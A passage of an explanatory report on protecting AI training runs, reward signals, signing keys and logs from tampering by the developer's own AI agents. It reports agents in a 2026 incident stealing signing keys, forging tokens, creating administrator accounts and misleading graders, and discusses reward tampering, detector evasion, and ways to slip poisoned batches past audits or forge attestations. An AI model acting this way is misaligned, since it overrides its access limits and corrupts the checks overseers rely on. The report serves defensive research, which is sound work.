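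Liu and Sharma did try one attack, in which they gave the software to an AI model, Kimi K3, and asked it to produce a valid record for a model that had trained on undeclared data. It did not succeed in eight hours. They call this test minimal and don't claim that the program is fully secure. The agents in the July incident worked for days and shared what they learned, so one failed attempt by one model is little reassurance. Moving the signing program into a TEE or onto a separate machine would be safer, but then the verifier would again depend on isolated hardware.

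### How many bad steps an audit catches

If the verifier replays each step with probability p, and a replay always exposes an invalid step, then k invalid steps all go undetected with probability (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Invalid steps | Replay 1% of steps | Replay 5% | Replay 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% escape | 95% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 0.003% |
| 300 | 5% | Under 0.0001% | Effectively zero |

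Random replay is therefore very good at catching a trainer who cheats throughout a run, for example by skipping a tenth of the work. It is nearly useless against a single harmful step, because the verifier would have to replay 95% of the run to have a 95% chance of catching it.

A tamperer can make random replay less likely to catch an attack by concentrating the damage. Liu and Sharma spread their attacks evenly over the run, which makes them easier to catch this way. An agent that puts 300 poisoned examples in 300 different batches has a 5% chance of escaping an audit that replays a random 1% of batches. If it packs them all into one large batch, the chance is 99%. A single batch might have less lasting effect on the model, but an agent might accept that near the end of training, when few steps remain to undo the change.

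Longer intervals don't make a single bad step easier to catch. If the verifier checks 1% of OVIG's 2,000-step intervals, it still has a 99% chance of missing the one that contains the bad step.

However, swapping the stored weights between two steps is easier to catch. As in the signing-service example, a full digest will show the difference, and a sketch usually will too, regardless of which steps are sampled for replay. Random replay is needed when the agent changes what happens during a step.

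A verifier could also replay steps that look suspicious, such as those with an unusually large gradient. Fang and colleagues' work suggests doing this in addition to random checks, since a forger who knows what counts as suspicious can avoid it. Keeping every checkpoint would also let investigators return to a particular day of training after an incident, but it would take a lot of storage.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

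A cryptographic proof could in principle cover every step of training. A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show a verifier that a computation followed its rules without revealing the private data it used. The trainer would publish digests of the data and weights, along with a proof that the declared training on that data produces those weights. The verifier would check only the proof, which can be much faster than repeating the training.

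Garg and colleagues applied zero-knowledge proofs to training in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023). Liu and Sharma count this method among several that work only for very small models. Later systems are faster but still far from practical for a large run. VeriLoRA, which covers only LoRA fine-tuning, needs about 250 seconds to prove one step for a 13-billion-parameter model. Proving a million such steps one after another would take nearly eight years.

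Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues blame the slow progress partly on a mismatch in arithmetic. Earlier systems prove statements about exact whole-number arithmetic, so they must first convert the model to fixed-point numbers. The proof then covers a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed with its own rounding, so it can't establish which operations produced the exact weights.

A June 2026 proposal would prove selected pieces of the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic. Before training, the developer publishes a digest that commits it to the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights. During training, the GPUs publish Merkle roots of intermediate results in every layer. An auditor also attaches passive taps to the network cables and hashes the traffic between machines, so the developer can't easily fabricate a training run.

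The auditor then picks a step, a layer and a random sample of entries. The developer repeats the step and proves that those entries follow from the committed inputs. With 4,605 sampled entries, an error affecting at least 1% of the entries has about a one in 10²⁰ chance of going undetected. Like random replay, this check is weak against rare errors. An error in 0.01% of the entries would go undetected about 63% of the time, even if the auditor picked the right step.

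The taps would appeal to a developer worried about its own agents, because an agent inside the cluster would find it hard to alter a device that only monitors traffic and that someone outside the company controls. But the taps don't capture traffic between GPUs within one machine, and nobody has yet built software that reliably matches network traffic to the calculations that produced it.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, mostly to make the calculations repeatable. They think a working prototype could be ready in about three years. The system doesn't exist yet, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients, for a model with at least a million parameters. They say nobody has done this. They presumably mean in true floating-point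 arithmetic, since they credit earlier systems with proving it for larger models in simplified form.

They object to relying on chip vendors instead because only a few companies make the hardware, and countries that don't trust one another are unlikely to accept an arms-control system that depends on a single company's supply chain. They also object that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

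Both points are reasonable for an international treaty, but they matter less when a company wants protection from its own models, because the company already trusts NVIDIA's chips to run its training and their confidential mode is available now. In the proposal's easier version, network cards that sign their own reports replace the taps, so the auditor would still have to trust the cards' maker.

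### Who should do the checking

The methods place very different demands on a verifier, and this affects who could do the job.

| Method | What the trainer provides | What the verifier computes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Checkpoints, ordered data, settings | Training steps for selected intervals |
| OVIG | Checkpoints and optimizer state at interval ends, data, settings | Training steps for random intervals, comparing gradients |
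| Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud | Checkpoints, ordered data | Predictions on the data, without training |
| Training Witnesses | Signed chain, starting and final weights | Signatures, hashes and sketches |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Digests and proofs, plus access for network taps | Short proofs and comparisons with network hashes |

A developer could have a separate internal team replay part of the training run on machines that the developer's coding agents can't reach. This would keep the data and weights inside the company. Replaying 1% of Olmo 3's 47 days of training would take about 11 hours on a cluster of the same size. Because replay is mechanical, the team wouldn't need to delegate the checking to AI agents, as the investigators of the July incident had to.

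But an internal team may not have the time or incentive to look closely, and outsiders would have to take its word. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes this argument for outside assessors. Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deception, is mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. It suspects that signs of scheming may be visible partway through training but gone by release. Apollo plans to offer these assessments itself, so it would benefit if the idea were adopted.

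It proposes three levels of access. In checkpoint evaluations, assessors test intermediate versions of the model without seeing any training data. In data inspections, they also examine the training examples, the reinforcement learning tasks and graders, and the model's answers. In process reviews, the developer gives them a log of the changes it made during training and the problems that prompted each change.

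Confidentiality is the obvious obstacle. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that a person could pass on in a sentence, such as a detail of the algorithm. A developer can protect bulk data by having assessors work on its own machines and limiting how much they can copy out. Developers usually protect the other kind with a legal agreement. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs or the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints.

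Computing power is another obstacle to outside replay. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes a case where outside experts reviewed the company's methods instead of running their own evaluations, because large experiments needed infrastructure that few organisations outside the major labs have. Outsiders verifying a frontier run might have to borrow the developer's cluster, and would then need to be sure that the developer's agents couldn't interfere with the replay.

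Assessors and replay would complement each other. An assessor who tests an intermediate checkpoint learns little if an agent has replaced the file, and replaying the steps around it could show whether it belongs to the run. But replay can't do the assessor's job, particularly in reinforcement learning, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave for later. A verifier can start from the recorded answers and scores and confirm that they lead to the stated weights, but the weights would match even if the model had fooled the grader.

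## Protecting the reward by securing its channel or by removing the incentive to tamper

Since replay can't reveal that a model fooled its grader, the developer has to protect the score itself. One way is to secure the channel the score passes through, from the evidence that reaches the grader to the number that reaches the training program. Leike and colleagues suggested this kind of defence to strengthen the integrity of the reward process. They thought that whether tampering became a problem in practice would depend on how carefully developers followed good software design.

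In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) try to design agents that have nothing to gain from tampering. They don't expect isolation or encryption to keep working indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. If an agent's objective gives it no reason to tamper, greater capability won't either, so they describe their designs as robust to any increase in capability. Tom Everitt worked on both papers, so the two approaches don't come from opposing groups of researchers.

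### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

Everitt and colleagues write the reward as R(S; Θ), where S is the state of the world and Θ is the set of parameters that determine what the function rewards. Reward function tampering changes either Θ, the program that applies it, or that program's output. It also includes interfering with the feedback people use to correct Θ. Input tampering changes only the information the function receives about S.

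Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants only diamonds there. Θ consists of two numbers, d and r, and the reward at each step is:

R = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

Each number is either 1 or −1. Both start with the wrong values, d = −1 and r = 1. A user stands on one tile, and when the agent visits that tile, the numbers change to the right values, d = 1 and r = −1. For each number, the grid also has a tile that flips its sign when the agent steps on it. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both numbers to 1 and collect everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it receives 2 at every step, while the right values would give it 0.

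In another version of the grid, the reward function's information about the goal area comes only from the agent's camera. The agent can stick pictures of diamonds on the lens, and it gets the most reward by covering the whole view with them and walking to the goal area. This leaves the reward function itself unchanged. Similarly, the agent at OpenAI reset its machine's clock so that a post would show the required time.

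### A signed reward record

Signatures protect against one of these kinds of tampering much better than the other. The scheme below is an example built from the tools in earlier sections, not a description of any developer's system.

Suppose a model is learning to repair software. At step 400 of run 12 it tries to fix a sorting function, and its fix passes 7 of 20 tests, which earns a score of 0.35. The grader runs on a separate machine that the model can't log in to. After grading, a small signing program on that machine signs a record:

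(run 12, step 400, T, G, n = 51,207, score 0.35)

T is the digest of the attempt's full trajectory, which consists of the task, the model's commands and their outputs. G is the digest of the grader. The signing program has to compute G itself before the grader starts, because an altered grader could report the approved digest. The sequence number, n, goes up by one with every record.

Before the training program uses the score, it checks the signature and confirms that the run and step are current. It hashes the trajectory it is about to learn from and compares the result with T. It then compares G with the digest the developer approved and checks that n follows the last number it accepted.

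| Attack | What the agent does | What the training program finds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the score | Changes 0.35 to 1.0 in the stored record | The signature doesn't match |
| Replaying an old score | Submits a genuine record from step 310 with a score of 1.0 | The signature is valid, but the step, sequence number and trajectory digest are wrong |
| Swapping the grader | Installs a grader that gives every attempt 1.0 | The record contains the digest of the new grader, not G |
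| Giving false evidence | Replaces the test program in its own environment with a script that prints "20 passed" | Nothing wrong |

The sequence number also exposes deletions. An agent that intercepts its low scores will leave gaps in the numbering, so it couldn't raise its average unnoticed. It could still stall the run by blocking scores.

Editing, replaying and swapping all interfere with the reward function or its output. The false test report is instead a case of input tampering. The approved grader reads "20 passed" and correctly computes a reward of 1.0, and the signing program then signs a record in which every field is accurate.

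In this example, the developer can fix the problem by running the tests on the grading machine, so that the evidence no longer comes from the agent's environment. The model's code would then run on the grading machine too, so the developer would have to isolate it from the signing program. Many tasks have no such fix. If the reward depends on whether a customer was satisfied or a research result was sound, for example, the evidence comes from people and systems that the agent deals with as part of its job.

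Leike and colleagues recommend retraining a learned reward model alongside the agent, because agents learn to exploit a frozen one. Somebody then has to approve the new G that each update produces. If an agent has already influenced the feedback used for the update, the developer will approve the digest of a corrupted reward model, just as the engineers in the product-review example approved the root of an altered dataset.

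Physically separating the reward channel from the agent's environment has worked well in simpler settings. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) note in *REALab* that simulators usually keep the reward channel separate from the simulated world, and that developers often keep a robot's work area apart from the machines that calculate its reward. They accept that careful design can sometimes secure the feedback, but expect this to be harder when the agent has to interact with its human supervisors.

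### Agents with nothing to gain

Everitt and colleagues' best-developed answer to reward function tampering is to change which reward parameters an agent uses when it plans. At time k, a standard agent picks actions to maximise the sum on the first line below, evaluating each future state with the parameters that will apply when that state is reached. An agent that uses current reward function optimization, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, maximises the sum on the second line.

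Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

At the start, the grid has d = −1 and r = 1. The standard agent expects 2 per step from flipping d and then delivering one diamond and one rock. The other agent judges the same result with the parameters from before the flip and expects −1 + 1 = 0. It would get 1 by delivering the rock alone, so flipping d doesn't help it.

That agent still has the wrong goal, however, and whether it avoids the user depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. If it expects its later self to follow the corrected parameters, it has a reason to prevent the correction, so it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. If it plans as though it will always use its current parameters, it has no reason to avoid the user, and in the grid it gets the right values and collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this second agent TI-ignoring because it ignores the time-inconsistency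 of its own goals.

The proof for the TI-ignoring agent assumes that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on the parameters. It also assumes that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can read the function, for example, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

Another design, direct learning, treats the right parameters as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Forging the evidence wouldn't change the fact, so an agent that understood the forgery would gain nothing from it. But the designer has to specify in advance how feedback, including corrupted feedback, relates to what the user wants. The agent can't learn this relationship from experience because it never observes the true reward. The agent also has an incentive to seek more information,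 and Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcibly interrogates its user.

A counterfactual agent doesn't need that relationship to be specified. It predicts which reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there, and pursues that function. Its real actions can't change what would have happened under the harmless policy. The design assumes that the agent can learn enough about how the user updates the reward function to predict this, and the predictions can take a lot of computation. The agent may also ignore a genuine correction if the user would not have made it under the harmless policy.

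None of these designs prevents input tampering, such as an agent sticking pictures on its camera lens. One remedy is to make the reward depend on the whole history of observations and actions. In the camera grid, the function could give reward only if the agent takes one step up, moves right and then stops. This works whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, but a designer who already knows that policy could program it directly.

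A more useful remedy is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on the raw image. An agent that has stuck a picture on its lens knows that no diamond is there. This remedy assumes that the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly, and that the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has made progress. For a language model, it would also require a reliable way to read beliefs from the network's internal activity, which is a hard research problem.

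Everitt and colleagues suggest combining a belief-based reward with a TI-ignoring agent to cover both kinds of tampering. But their results concern the objective designers write down, and the researchers explicitly leave aside whether a trained model ends up pursuing it. This is a large gap for language models, because if a model happens to tamper during training and the false score is accepted, ordinary reinforcement learning will strengthen the tampering, whatever objective the designers had in mind.

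### Decoupled approval and the REALab tests

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, change the training update. They replace the reward with approval, a supervisor's rating of an action that already accounts for the action's later consequences. Training can then be myopic, maximising the rating of each action separately and giving no credit for later ratings.

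They also have the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy at each step. The agent carries out one, the supervisor rates the other, and the update applies only to the rated action.

Suppose an agent can either work or tamper. The supervisor gives working a true rating of 1 and tampering a true rating of 0, but tampering adds 10 to the rating returned at that step. The agent currently works half of the time and tampers the other half.

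| Rated action | True rating | Average rating received, same action rated and taken | Average rating received, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Tamper | 0 | 10 | 5 |

When the supervisor rates the action the agent takes, tampering looks ten times as good as working. Under decoupling, the agent tampers half the time regardless of which action the supervisor rates, so both actions' average ratings rise by 5 and working keeps its true lead of 1. In policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, a bonus that doesn't depend on the rated action adds zero to the update on average.

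The proof needs this bonus to be the same for every rated action, and Uesato and colleagues say this assumption is too strong for many real settings. Suppose the agent tampers by persuading the supervisor to approve of tampering, so that only ratings of tampering get the extra 10. If the agent tampers a fraction p of the time, tampering receives an average of 10p and working receives 1. At p = 0.5, training reinforces tampering, but below p = 0.1 it favours work. Uesato and colleagues suspect their method can tolerate such actions when they are rare, but they haven't proved it.

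They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar and colleagues built so that agents could physically interfere with their own feedback. The simulator stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry. In the main task, the agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

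| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward stored out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent mostly ignored the apples and moved the blocks. The agent with a secure reward had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks but still did so in 6% of episodes. Decoupled approval seems to have reduced tampering to roughly this accidental rate. With Q-learning, another training method, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%.

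Myopic approval prevented most of the tampering even without decoupling. Agents trained this way didn't seek out the blocks, but they picked one up if collecting apples brought them close to it. Myopia alone might therefore be enough when tampering requires a detour. It would be less reliable for a coding agent, because one high-level action, such as running a script, can set off a long series of steps.

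The detector's failure shows the risk of relying on monitoring. Uesato and colleagues trained it on examples of tampering, and it caught every tampering episode by a standard agent that it had never seen. They then used it to penalise a new agent during training and to end any episode in which it reported tampering. The agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. They suggest that a detector can also help developers decide whether to release a system. But if the agent has learned to evade the detector, developers may wrongly conclude that the tampering has stopped.

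The tests gave decoupled approval an important advantage because the ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from the true reward and so knew which actions were good. Training also took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Kumar and colleagues add that agents in REALab can do their tasks without touching the blocks, while a personal assistant can't avoid influencing the person who rates it. They regard failure in REALab as a good reason not to deploy a design, but don't take success as proof that it is safe.

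Applying decoupling to a language model would mean rating a command that nobody has run. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are harder to give because the supervisor has to predict the result. A test suite can't give them because it scores code by running it, so developers would lose the automatic grading that makes reinforcement learning on code practical.

*MONA* (2025) proposes pairing myopic training with approval based on an action's expected later effects, to reduce multi-step reward hacking. The REALab results suggest that this pairing would be weakest against single-step tampering, unless the developer also decouples the rating from the action.

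### Where each defence depends on the other

Training that removes an incentive is still software, so an agent with access to the training code could put the incentive back. For example, decoupled approval turns into ordinary approval training if the rated action is always the action the agent takes, and an agent could make that change by editing one line. The signing service in the earlier example would catch the edit because it changes the code's digest.

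Decoupled approval also requires the agent's behaviour to be independent of the question the supervisor is answering. An agent that could read the pending question could tamper only when doing so would help it. To prevent this, the training program could use a separate machine to sample the action to be rated and send it directly to the supervisor over an authenticated channel.

A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to alter or protect its reward function. Everitt and colleagues present this as a choice between an agent that guards its reward function against accidents and one that lets its user change it. A developer who wants to keep control would choose the second, and would then need something else, such as the signed grader digest, to stop an outsider or another agent from changing the function.

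Signatures don't detect the false test report, so a developer who can't collect the evidence independently has to rely on the agent having no reason to forge it. Uesato and colleagues recommend both penalizing the tampering that people notice and using a training method that avoids rewarding the tampering they miss.

### Models that have never tampered

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a secure channel might not be enough, even if it keeps a model from ever profiting from tampering during training. They compare the model to a bear cub that learns tricks in exchange for fish and, once grown, may realise that it can take the fish from the trainer's hands.

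A model that has always earned reward by doing tasks might work out that every success ended with a high number in some memory location. If it later got access to that location, it could give itself the maximum reward at every step without doing any tasks. It would then have a reason to stop people from reversing the change or switching the model off, and to behave well until it could stop them.

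Such a model would have a perfect set of signed reward records. They would be good evidence of the scores it had received, but almost no help in predicting how it would behave once it could change those scores.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the model would need a deep understanding of computing and machine learning to predict that something it had never tried would work. They expect AI companies to give models this understanding, because the companies are deliberately improving their models' research skills. The agents in the July 2026 incident already had some of it. They worked out how to compute valid flags and studied the scorer for days.

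The argument is weaker where it assumes that the model has learned to seek reward. Bengio and colleagues call tampering the uniquely correct way to generalise, but that holds only for an agent whose goal is the reward itself. If finishing the task and receiving a high reward always went together in training, the model could have learned either goal, and a model whose goal was the task would gain nothing by tampering with the reward. In an example from their own paper, a game agent trained to collect a coin at the end of a level learned to run to the end instead, because its training didn't distinguish the two goals. Developers therefore can't assume that a model has learned the harmless goal, and models in "Sycophancy to Subterfuge" gave reason for caution by editing their reward code without being trained to do so.

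Everitt and colleagues offer a partial reply. Tampering is the best strategy for an agent that maximises the reward it will receive, but not for one that judges the future with its current reward function, however well it understands its own hardware. This works only if training produces an agent that actually has that objective. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent can still have an incentive to tamper if checks prevented it from tampering throughout training, and say that the answer depends on how models generalise. Kumar and colleagues considered a similar scenario, in which an AI that runs a company takes over the tools its owners use to monitor it. In 2020 they thought this kind of generalisation was far beyond existing systems, but still wanted any complete solution to cover it.

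Bengio and colleagues would prefer not to build such agents. They propose a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and that could also check the actions of other AI systems. They are pessimistic about containment, and say that people have found ways to defeat every conventional safety mechanism tried on AI so far. The research they cite is about jailbreaks, so it is weak evidence about whether a model could reach a signing key on a separate machine.

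## Whether keys and logs can stay out of reach of a capable system

Signed checkpoints, logs and reward records can be trusted only if the model can't use the signing key for its own ends. Supporters of isolated hardware expect it to protect at least the key. Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most barriers eventually. Both may be right, because an agent could get a false signature without stealing the key.

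### Three ways to lose control of a key

An agent might copy the key and sign anything from any machine. It might instead trick the signer into signing something false. Or it might compromise a person, account or service with authority over the key and change what the signer accepts.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents copied a signing key and got a server to sign a token for them, using only software. They copied the package server's signing key on July 13. A day earlier, according to OpenAI, an agent had downloaded a private 731-megabyte file with a token forged from Hugging Face's own signing material. In the June 26 attack, the agents sent the server a request with an invalid signature, and it returned an administrator token with a valid one.

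On July 19, agents reached services with authority over other systems. They stole tokens from the platform that automatically builds and tests software for OpenAI's research environment, and gained access to tokens for the service that manages cloud identities. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

| Failure | Protection from an HSM | Protection from a TEE |
|---|---|---|
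| Copying the key | Strong, unless the device has a flaw | Strong against software, unless the isolation has a flaw |
| Tricking the signer | None, if an authorised program sends the false digest | Partial: a checker can reject unapproved programs, but not false data given to an approved one |
| Taking over the authority | Little, if one administrator can authorise new programs | Little, if one administrator can approve new code |

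In the product-review example, an agent that controlled the account for editing the policy could replace R with the root of an altered dataset. The service would then sign every checkpoint, even though the key never left the HSM. Isolated hardware therefore solves copying much better than it solves the other two problems.

### Attacks on TEEs with physical access

Even the protection against copying has limits. In 2025, academic researchers published three TEE attacks that use an interposer, a small device fitted between a server's processor and its memory.

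The attacks exploit the way server chips encrypt memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Someone watching the memory traffic can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it, and can sometimes work out a secret from the pattern. Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, compared with up to a terabyte for the server design.

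WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, targeted Intel's SGX on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. SecurityWeek reports that the attack needed physical access and a device made from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. The researchers extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. They could use that key to forge quotes, the signed reports a remote checker relies on.

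Battering RAM used a cheaper device that could also change where the processor's requests went. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with the University of Birmingham, puts the cost below 50 euros. It worked against SGX and SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for isolating virtual machines. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that the device can later be switched to a malicious mode, in which it can corrupt protected memory or replay old contents. A check made only at startup, as NVIDIA describes for its GPUs, would be poor protection against such a device.

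TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, again for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues used it to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines that had Intel's full trust status.

| Attack | Technology attacked | What the researchers obtained | Forged attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | SGX, with DDR4 | The machine's attestation key | Yes |
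| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | The ability to read, corrupt or replay protected memory | Yes, according to Keysight |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program in an AMD virtual machine | Yes, for SGX and TDX |

(Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, describes both DDR4 attacks as defeating attestation.)

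Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's check while running GPU jobs without protection, by presenting a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. A developer that relies on confidential GPUs therefore needs proof that the attested GPU is attached to the attested CPU, as well as two valid signatures.

Intel responded that these attacks fall outside the protection it promises. It said that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against corruption or replay by someone with physical access, and that it didn't plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It also pointed to an optional integrity mode that offers additional protection. Asad and Grunseid's description of TDX as detecting corrupted or replayed memory is therefore safer to rely on for software attacks than for physical ones.

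After the DDR5 attack, Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its position had not changed. AMD also regards such attacks as out of scope, and SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue mitigations. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that a microcode update, which changes a processor's low-level instructions, can't fix the encryption in current chips. They expect the attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

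The vendors' position is reasonable for a developer that trains in its own guarded building, but harder to accept for anyone who uses a TEE because they don't trust the machine's owner.

### What an agent could do with software alone

The TEE.fail attack reads memory traffic through an interposer, a device fitted to a memory slot. An agent can't install one itself, so it would need to persuade, pay or deceive a person with access to the machine. The attack also involved modifying the server's operating system, which an agent with administrator rights could do, but without the interposer it would have no memory traffic to read.

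However, the agent might be able to use a key that somebody else had extracted. Chuang and colleagues found that a leaked attestation key can be used to sign forged reports on any processor. Agents in the July incident were good at finding other people's leaked credentials, and found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a single public dataset. If an agent found a leaked attestation key in the same way, it could forge a report that its own program was the approved one, running in environment E, and the signing service in the product-review example would accept the report.

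A developer can close this route by accepting attestations only from a list of processors it knows are in a secure place. Chuang and colleagues say several cryptocurrency projects are adopting this approach. Keeping such a list should be easier for an AI company, which knows what machines it trains on, than for an open network that anybody can join.

Software can also exploit some TEE flaws directly. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists CacheWarp (2023) as the first software-based attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against altered memory. It also lists attacks on Intel's TDX in 2024 and Google's 2025 discovery that AMD processors could accept malicious microcode because of a weak signature check. These flaws matter more for AI agents than the interposers do, because exploiting them doesn't require physical access to the hardware.

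People found those flaws, and it is uncertain whether a model could find the next one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, Astra escaped a browser's sandbox and combined several new flaws in a hardened operating system to raise an ordinary user's rights to an administrator's. OpenAI doesn't mention a test against a TEE or an HSM.

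A system with only software access couldn't repeat the three interposer attacks, but it might achieve the same result another way. The long-term signing key is probably safer in an HSM than in a TEE on the training machine, because an HSM accepts a small set of commands and doesn't have to run a training program full of code that agents may have written. But the HSM's firmware can still have bugs.

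### Logs that protect their own past

Cryptographers have long designed systems on the assumption that an intruder will eventually get in. In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described a forward-secure log, meaning one whose earlier entries stay protected after a break-in, and Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a similar design in 1998.

The log uses an authentication code, a short value that anyone with a secret key can compute for a message and check. It resembles a signature, except that the same key does both jobs. The logging machine changes its key after every entry:

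kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

The logger uses key kᵢ to compute an authentication code for entry i, which also covers the previous entry's code. It then hashes kᵢ to get kᵢ₊₁ and erases kᵢ. A verifier on another machine keeps the first key and can recompute all the others. Anyone who steals a key can compute the later keys but not the earlier ones, because a sound hash function's input can't feasibly be found from its output.

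Suppose an agent breaks in just before entry 500. The machine has erased the keys for entries 1 to 499, so the agent finds only k₅₀₀. The machine also sends the verifier a copy of its latest code after every 50 entries, and last did so after entry 450.

| Entries | What the agent can do | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 450 | Alter or delete them, but not compute matching codes | Wrong codes, or missing entries that the copy of code 450 shows must exist |
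| 451 to 499 | Alter them without matching codes, or delete them and make the machine appear to have crashed | Wrong codes, or a log that stops at 450 |
| 500 onwards | Write anything, with valid codes | Nothing wrong |

The copy held elsewhere matters because the agent can hide old entries by deleting them, without forging any. Without a copy, it could delete everything after entry 200 and leave a short log in which every code was correct, though it couldn't write a new entry 201 because it doesn't have that key. If the machine sent out a copy after every entry, the verifier would also notice the loss of entries 451 to 499.

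The number of log entries an intruder can forge depends on how quickly somebody notices the break-in. Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's first package server on June 26, and OpenAI took it offline on July 5. They gained the same access to the rebuilt server on July 13, and OpenAI didn't begin to respond until July 19. A forward-secure log would have preserved the entries from before each break-in, but the agents could have forged about nine days of entries on the first server and six on the second.

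The design also fails if an old key survives in a backup or a copy of the disk. On July 19, agents attached a cloned disk from one of OpenAI's worker machines. If such a clone contained k₃₀₀, an agent could compute valid codes for entry 300 and everything after it. In the example above, the verifier's copy of code 450 would still expose any change up to that entry, because each code depends on the ones before it. But the agent could rewrite entries 451 to 499 undetected, and if the machine had never sent out a copy, the agent could rewrite everything from entry 300 onwards. Keeping the current key in a separate device would reduce this risk. The verifier's first key needs even better protection, because whoever has it can forge the whole log.

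Training Witnesses derives its signing keys in the same way.

### Dividing and limiting authority

A threshold signature scheme divides a private key into shares held by different machines. With five shares and a threshold of three, any three machines can produce a signature together, but an attacker who steals only two shares cannot. In many such schemes the full key never exists in one place, even during signing.

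If an agent had an independent 10% chance of compromising each machine, its chance of getting at least three of the five would be about 0.9%. But if all five machines run the same software under the same administrator account, one flaw or stolen password could compromise them all, raising the chance back to 10%. OpenAI draws a similar lesson from the July incident and recommends several independent controls for each security objective because no single control is fully robust.

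Threshold signing alone doesn't stop an agent from getting an altered checkpoint signed. If five machines sign whatever the training job sends them, all five will sign the altered checkpoint. Each machine needs to check the request independently, preferably with different software from the others and its own source for the approved digests.

An offline root key limits how long a stolen signing key remains useful. The developer keeps the root key on a device with no network connection and occasionally uses it to certify an online key for everyday signing. If an agent steals the online key, the developer revokes it and uses the root key to certify a new one. OpenAI's agents found the package server's master keys in an online secrets service, which is the kind of exposure an offline root key avoids.

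After replacing a stolen key, a developer still has to decide which of its old signatures to trust. If the thief had the key from July 13, a checkpoint signed on July 10 is fine, but one signed on July 15 is suspect. A thief can put any date on a forgery, so the developer needs an independent log to show which signatures existed before the theft. The developer also needs to work out when the theft happened, and should assume an earlier date if unsure.

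One-way export protects the log. A data diode is a device that lets data travel in only one direction, for example over an optical link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An agent on the training side can send entries but has no network path to read, change or delete them once they arrive. The receiving side can't send a request for a lost entry, so the sender has to number its entries and usually sends them more than once.

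An agent could still attack through the contents of an entry. A carefully written entry could exploit a flaw in a program that reads the protected log, or hide instructions that an AI model reading the log might follow. OpenAI found that models had tried to inject malicious code into an evaluator's container and to print text designed to mislead automated graders. An agent could also overload a logging system that doesn't limit how much it accepts. Heavy agent activity took the first package server offline on July 4.

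Two-person approval protects against a compromised administrator. Two people must approve any new dataset root, code digest or signing key, each on a device the agent can't reach. One stolen account, or one dishonest or careless employee, is then not enough to approve a change.

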